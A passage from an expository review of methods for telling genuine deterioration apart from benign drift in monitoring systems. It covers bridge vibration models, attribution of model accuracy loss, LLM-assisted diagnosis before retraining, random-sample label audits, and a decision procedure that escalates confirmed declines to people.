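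Shi, Worden and Cross (2018), in *A regime-switching cointegration approach for removing environmental and operational variations*, found that ordinary cointegration failed on the Z24 because the fairly steady combination it produced also smoothed out the damage. The second frequency related to the others differently in freezing and warmer weather, so a single set of weights couldn't fit both. The researchers therefore sorted the healthy readings by temperature, tried every possible split point, and estimated separate weights for each side. Splitting at 0.98°C gave the steadiest result. With those weights, the combination stayed mostly within its limits while the bridge was healthy and shifted sharply as soon as the damage began. Unlike ordinary cointegration, this version needs temperature readings to choose which weights to use.

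### When measured causes mislead

A temperature model is unreliable outside the range it was trained on. Soo Lon Wah and colleagues simulated a beam at temperatures from −20°C to 40°C. The temperature model correctly classified 98.3% of undamaged cases as undamaged when its training data covered that whole range, but only 59.7% when the data covered −10°C to 20°C. With the same narrower training range, a model that predicted one frequency from another correctly classified 96.7%.

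The model can also leave out a cause that nobody thought to measure. Worden and Cross (2018), in *On switching response surface models, with applications to the structural health monitoring of bridges*, describe a model of the Tamar Bridge in south-west England that predicted a natural frequency from traffic. It worked well except in a few short periods when, it turned out, strong winds were blowing across the deck. Above 25 miles an hour, these winds made the deck shake more. Adding the measured shaking to the model fixed the predictions, but Worden and Cross found this somewhat unsatisfactory because shaking is a response to the wind, not a root cause. If damage also made the deck shake more, a damage monitor using this model might treat part of the damage's effect on the frequency as normal.

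Cointegration can also miss some damage. In the example above, damage that lowered the two frequencies by 0.1 and 0.2 hertz would have the same effect as a warm day and leave the combination unchanged. Wear that affects every sensor on a machine could have nearly the same effect.

The most serious problem in detecting slow deterioration is that it may already be under way during the reference period. If a bridge weakens steadily from January to July while the weather warms, a model trained on those months can attribute the whole fall in the bridge's natural frequency to the warmth. The Z24 tests avoided this problem because the damage came after the training period. They show that measuring the weather can help separate its effects from damage when the reference data predate the damage, but they didn't cover a decline that had already begun during training.

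More flexible models may reduce false alarms. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026), which uses data from a Belgian railway bridge, lets the normal variability of the readings, as well as their average, depend on temperature.

### Records of intended change

Some deliberate changes leave a record. *Protecting a Moving Target* (Federico Maggi, William Robertson and colleagues, 2009) uses such a record to update detectors that learn what normal requests to a web application look like. When developers add a field to a form, the first requests that use it can look like attacks. But the application has to send people the new form before they can fill it in, so the detector can look for new links and fields in the application's responses and retrain only the affected parts of its baseline. This reduced false alarms in tests on real applications. The method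 assumes that the application hasn't been compromised, because an attacker who controlled it could publish a form that made later attacks look legitimate.

A maintenance log could do the same for machines. On the ships that Tveten and Stakkeland studied, an entry for the work on the cooling system would have explained the sudden change in motor temperature. But an entry shows only that someone meant to change something, not that the change was an improvement. Wear isn't logged, so a lasting change with no matching entry deserves attention, provided staff keep the log properly.

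The time of a reading also provides context. Park and colleagues treat drift and anomalies as a joint problem, whereas most earlier methods dealt with one and assumed that the other was rare or absent. Their detector can revive old normal patterns. They point out that frequent rain is normal in the monsoon season, but a detector designed for normal patterns that span the whole year may flag it. They also show a heart trace in which a raised level resembles earlier behaviour but is abnormal compared with the readings around it. Comparing a reading with its neighbours should help with a sudden irregular heartbeat, but it is less useful in a slow decline because the neighbouring readings have declined too.

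### Dividing up a fall in performance

*"Why did the Model Fail?"* (Haoran Zhang, Harvineet Singh and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate how much each change in the data contributed to a model's loss of accuracy. The method divides the process that produces the data into parts, such as the mix of patients and the relation between symptoms and illness, and estimates how well the model would have done if only some of those parts had changed.

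Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. With only the new mix of patients it would have been 86%, and with only the new relation 87%. If the mix changes first, it costs 4 points and the relation costs the other 6. If the relation changes first, it costs 3 points and the mix costs 7. The method averages over the possible orders, so it attributes 5.5 points to the mix and 4.5 to the relation. (This average is called a Shapley value.)

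The calculation needs correct answers from both periods, a diagram of what causes what, and enough overlap between the old and new data to reweight one to resemble the other. It also explains only drops in performance, so it would miss the worn bearings in the earlier example with 1,000 pumps, because the old rule stayed accurate there.

### Diagnosis before repair

*Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system should work out why a model has got worse before choosing a repair. In the proposed system, a statistical alarm triggers the process. A language model then receives summaries of the data from before and after the change and proposes explanations. In one case it suggested data entry errors because some insulin values were negative, which is impossible. The language model then proposes repairs, and the system tests them on a sample from after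 the change. The system makes a repair only if the result is better than doing nothing.

The main experiment used simulated patients and a model that predicted diabetes. At a single moment, the researchers changed how the patients' characteristics related to the disease and corrupted 5% of the values in some columns. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Method | 2 columns corrupted | 4 columns | 6 columns | 8 columns |
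|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 44% | 44% | 45% | 45% |
| Retraining on the new data | 70% | 69% | 67% | 50% |
| Diagnosis first | 93% | 87% | 79% | 68% |

The frozen model did worst because the disease had changed its pattern. The model with plain retraining learned both the new pattern and the corrupted values. The diagnosing system removed the patients whose records looked corrupted and retrained on the rest, so it learned the new pattern without the corrupted values.

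In another test on five standard data sets with corrupted inputs, the system beat every alternative. Its advantage was only two or three percentage points on airline data but more than 20 on some of the other sets.

These results are promising for sudden, obvious faults. A language model can supply knowledge that isn't in the data, such as the fact that nobody is 200 years old. But Rauba and colleagues found that the diagnoses improved as the corruption became more obvious, and a slow decline may never produce an impossible value. The system also chooses the repair that works best on current data. If every bearing in a fleet is wearing out, a repair that treats worn bearings as normal could easily score best.

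### Harder data or an outdated model

The metrics from Iovine and colleagues compare an older model with one trained on data from the year in question, which makes it possible to separate accuracy lost to harder data from accuracy lost because the older model is out of date. On their school portraits, one model's accuracy dropped from 99% to 77% around 1970, but this was still about 90% of the accuracy that newly trained models achieved, so the new models must have scored about 86%. Roughly 13 of the 22 lost points therefore came from harder data, and the other 9, which are all that retraining could recover, came from the older model being out of date.

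Another of their metrics uses accuracy in the training year as a fixed reference. It adds up how far accuracy in each later year differs from that reference, after subtracting a small allowance for chance, and reports when the total passes a limit. A rise in accuracy counts as drift too. On satellite images, the total took an average of six to seven years to pass the limit for all six models tested, which the researchers interpret as a common limit to adaptation. That interpretation is doubtful because the test covered at most six later years, and the metric records a seven when the total never passes the limit. For the one model whose results they list in full, eight of the ten values are sevens, so its average mostly reflects the length of the test.

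"Harder data" can also come from deterioration, such as a dirty camera lens, so the operator still has to find the cause. All of these metrics need correct answers for every period, and Iovine and colleagues calculate them only after the whole sequence is complete.

### Checking a random sample

Correct answers cost money, so operators want to collect them only when something has gone wrong. Changes in the inputs are a poor guide to when this has happened. In *McUDI*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict failures of hard disks and computing jobs. They counted a period as harmless if the model's error rate had not changed significantly. A standard test for changed inputs correctly classified only 9% of the harmless periods for disks and none for jobs. Restricting the test to the inputs each model relied on most raised these figures to 44% and 1%.

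A safer plan is to check a small random sample on a fixed schedule. Suppose a model was originally right 90% of the time and the operator wants to detect a fall to 85%. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the fall, the number of labels needed is

*n* = [(1.645√(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842√(0.85 × 0.15))/0.05]² ≈ 252.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and 80%. The operator could label 253 cases and report a fall if the model got 34 or more wrong.

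This calculation treats the original 90% as exact. If it also came from a sample, the operator would need about 540 old labels and 540 new ones. Repeated checks also require more labels. Twelve monthly checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Dividing the 5% among the twelve checks brings the requirement to about 480 labels a month. The sequential alarms described earlier are another way to handle repeated checks.

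Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% would take about 5,700 labels. Monthly samples of a few hundred can therefore reveal a slow decline only if the operator compares them with the original 90% rather than with the previous month's result.

The sample has to be random, because mechanics who open only the pumps that the software flags will never find the faults it misses. They should also count the faults, not just the software's mistakes. In a random sample of 250 of the 1,000 pumps, they would expect to find about 15 faulty ones in the first year and, if the bearings had worn, about 52 in the third. For rarer faults, the operator would need a larger sample or extra checks on the machines most likely to be faulty.

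### Labellers whose standards move

People who check the answers can also get used to a decline. Suppose the software's true accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, but the mechanics have seen so many worn bearings that they now accept a third of its errors as correct. The audit then measures a 10% error rate, the same as before the decline, instead of the true 15%.

An operator can test whether the labellers' standard has changed by mixing stored cases into each audit without telling them which they are. If mechanics judged 100 photographs of bearings faulty in the first year and now call only 67 of them faulty, their standard has moved. A physical measurement, such as the depth of wear in millimetres, is better where one exists.

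Sometimes the standard should change, as when doctors redefine a disease or engineers learn that a certain kind of wear is harmless. The operator can then have people label one set of cases by both the old and new standards, which separates the effect of the new definition from any change in the patients or machines. However, stored cases contain only the kinds of fault that someone had seen when the collection began. Labellers may also come to recognise the cases, so the operator needs enough of them to rotate.

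### A decision procedure

The procedure below is a synthesis of these methods and of the monitors with fixed references. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

Before deployment, the operator writes down what would count as deterioration in the system's accuracy and in whatever it monitors, and stores a labelled sample of healthy readings. Later data can't alter these criteria or the stored sample. When new readings differ from the sample by more than chance would explain, the operator checks measured causes such as load and temperature, then looks for a recorded change that matches the machines affected and the date the difference began. A random sample of new readings, labelled to the original standard, shows whether outcomes have become worse.

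| Outcomes by the original standard | Cause of the change | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No worse | Known | Adapt |
| No worse | Unknown | Adapt, and report the total change since the stored sample |
| Not yet known | Known or unknown | Hold the current baseline until the labels arrive |
| Worse | Known or unknown | Escalate to someone who can order repairs or change the standard |

A hold needs a deadline after which the case escalates automatically. Otherwise, a decline could go unnoticed indefinitely if the audit is never done. If a failure could injure someone, the operator should escalate at once and collect the labels afterwards.

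In the earlier example, 60 of the 1,000 pumps are faulty in the first year, and the company decides to count more than 10% faulty as deterioration. By the third year, the number of pumps reading above low has risen from 60 to 210. Load and temperature don't explain the rise. A contractor's records show lighter mountings on many of the pumps, but that doesn't rule out wear, so the software keeps its baseline unchanged while mechanics open 250 randomly chosen pumps.

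If they find about 15 faulty pumps, all with high readings, and the pumps with middle readings are the ones on the contractor's list, the company can adapt by flagging only high readings. If they find the same 15 but the list doesn't match, the software can still adapt, but it should report that 150 more pumps now read above low for an unknown reason. If they find about 52, the case escalates. If the result is close to 10%, they should open more pumps before deciding.

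Whatever the company decides, it keeps the first year's readings and verdicts. If bearings start to wear after the software adapts to the new mountings, the next audit will still compare the number of faulty pumps with the original 60.
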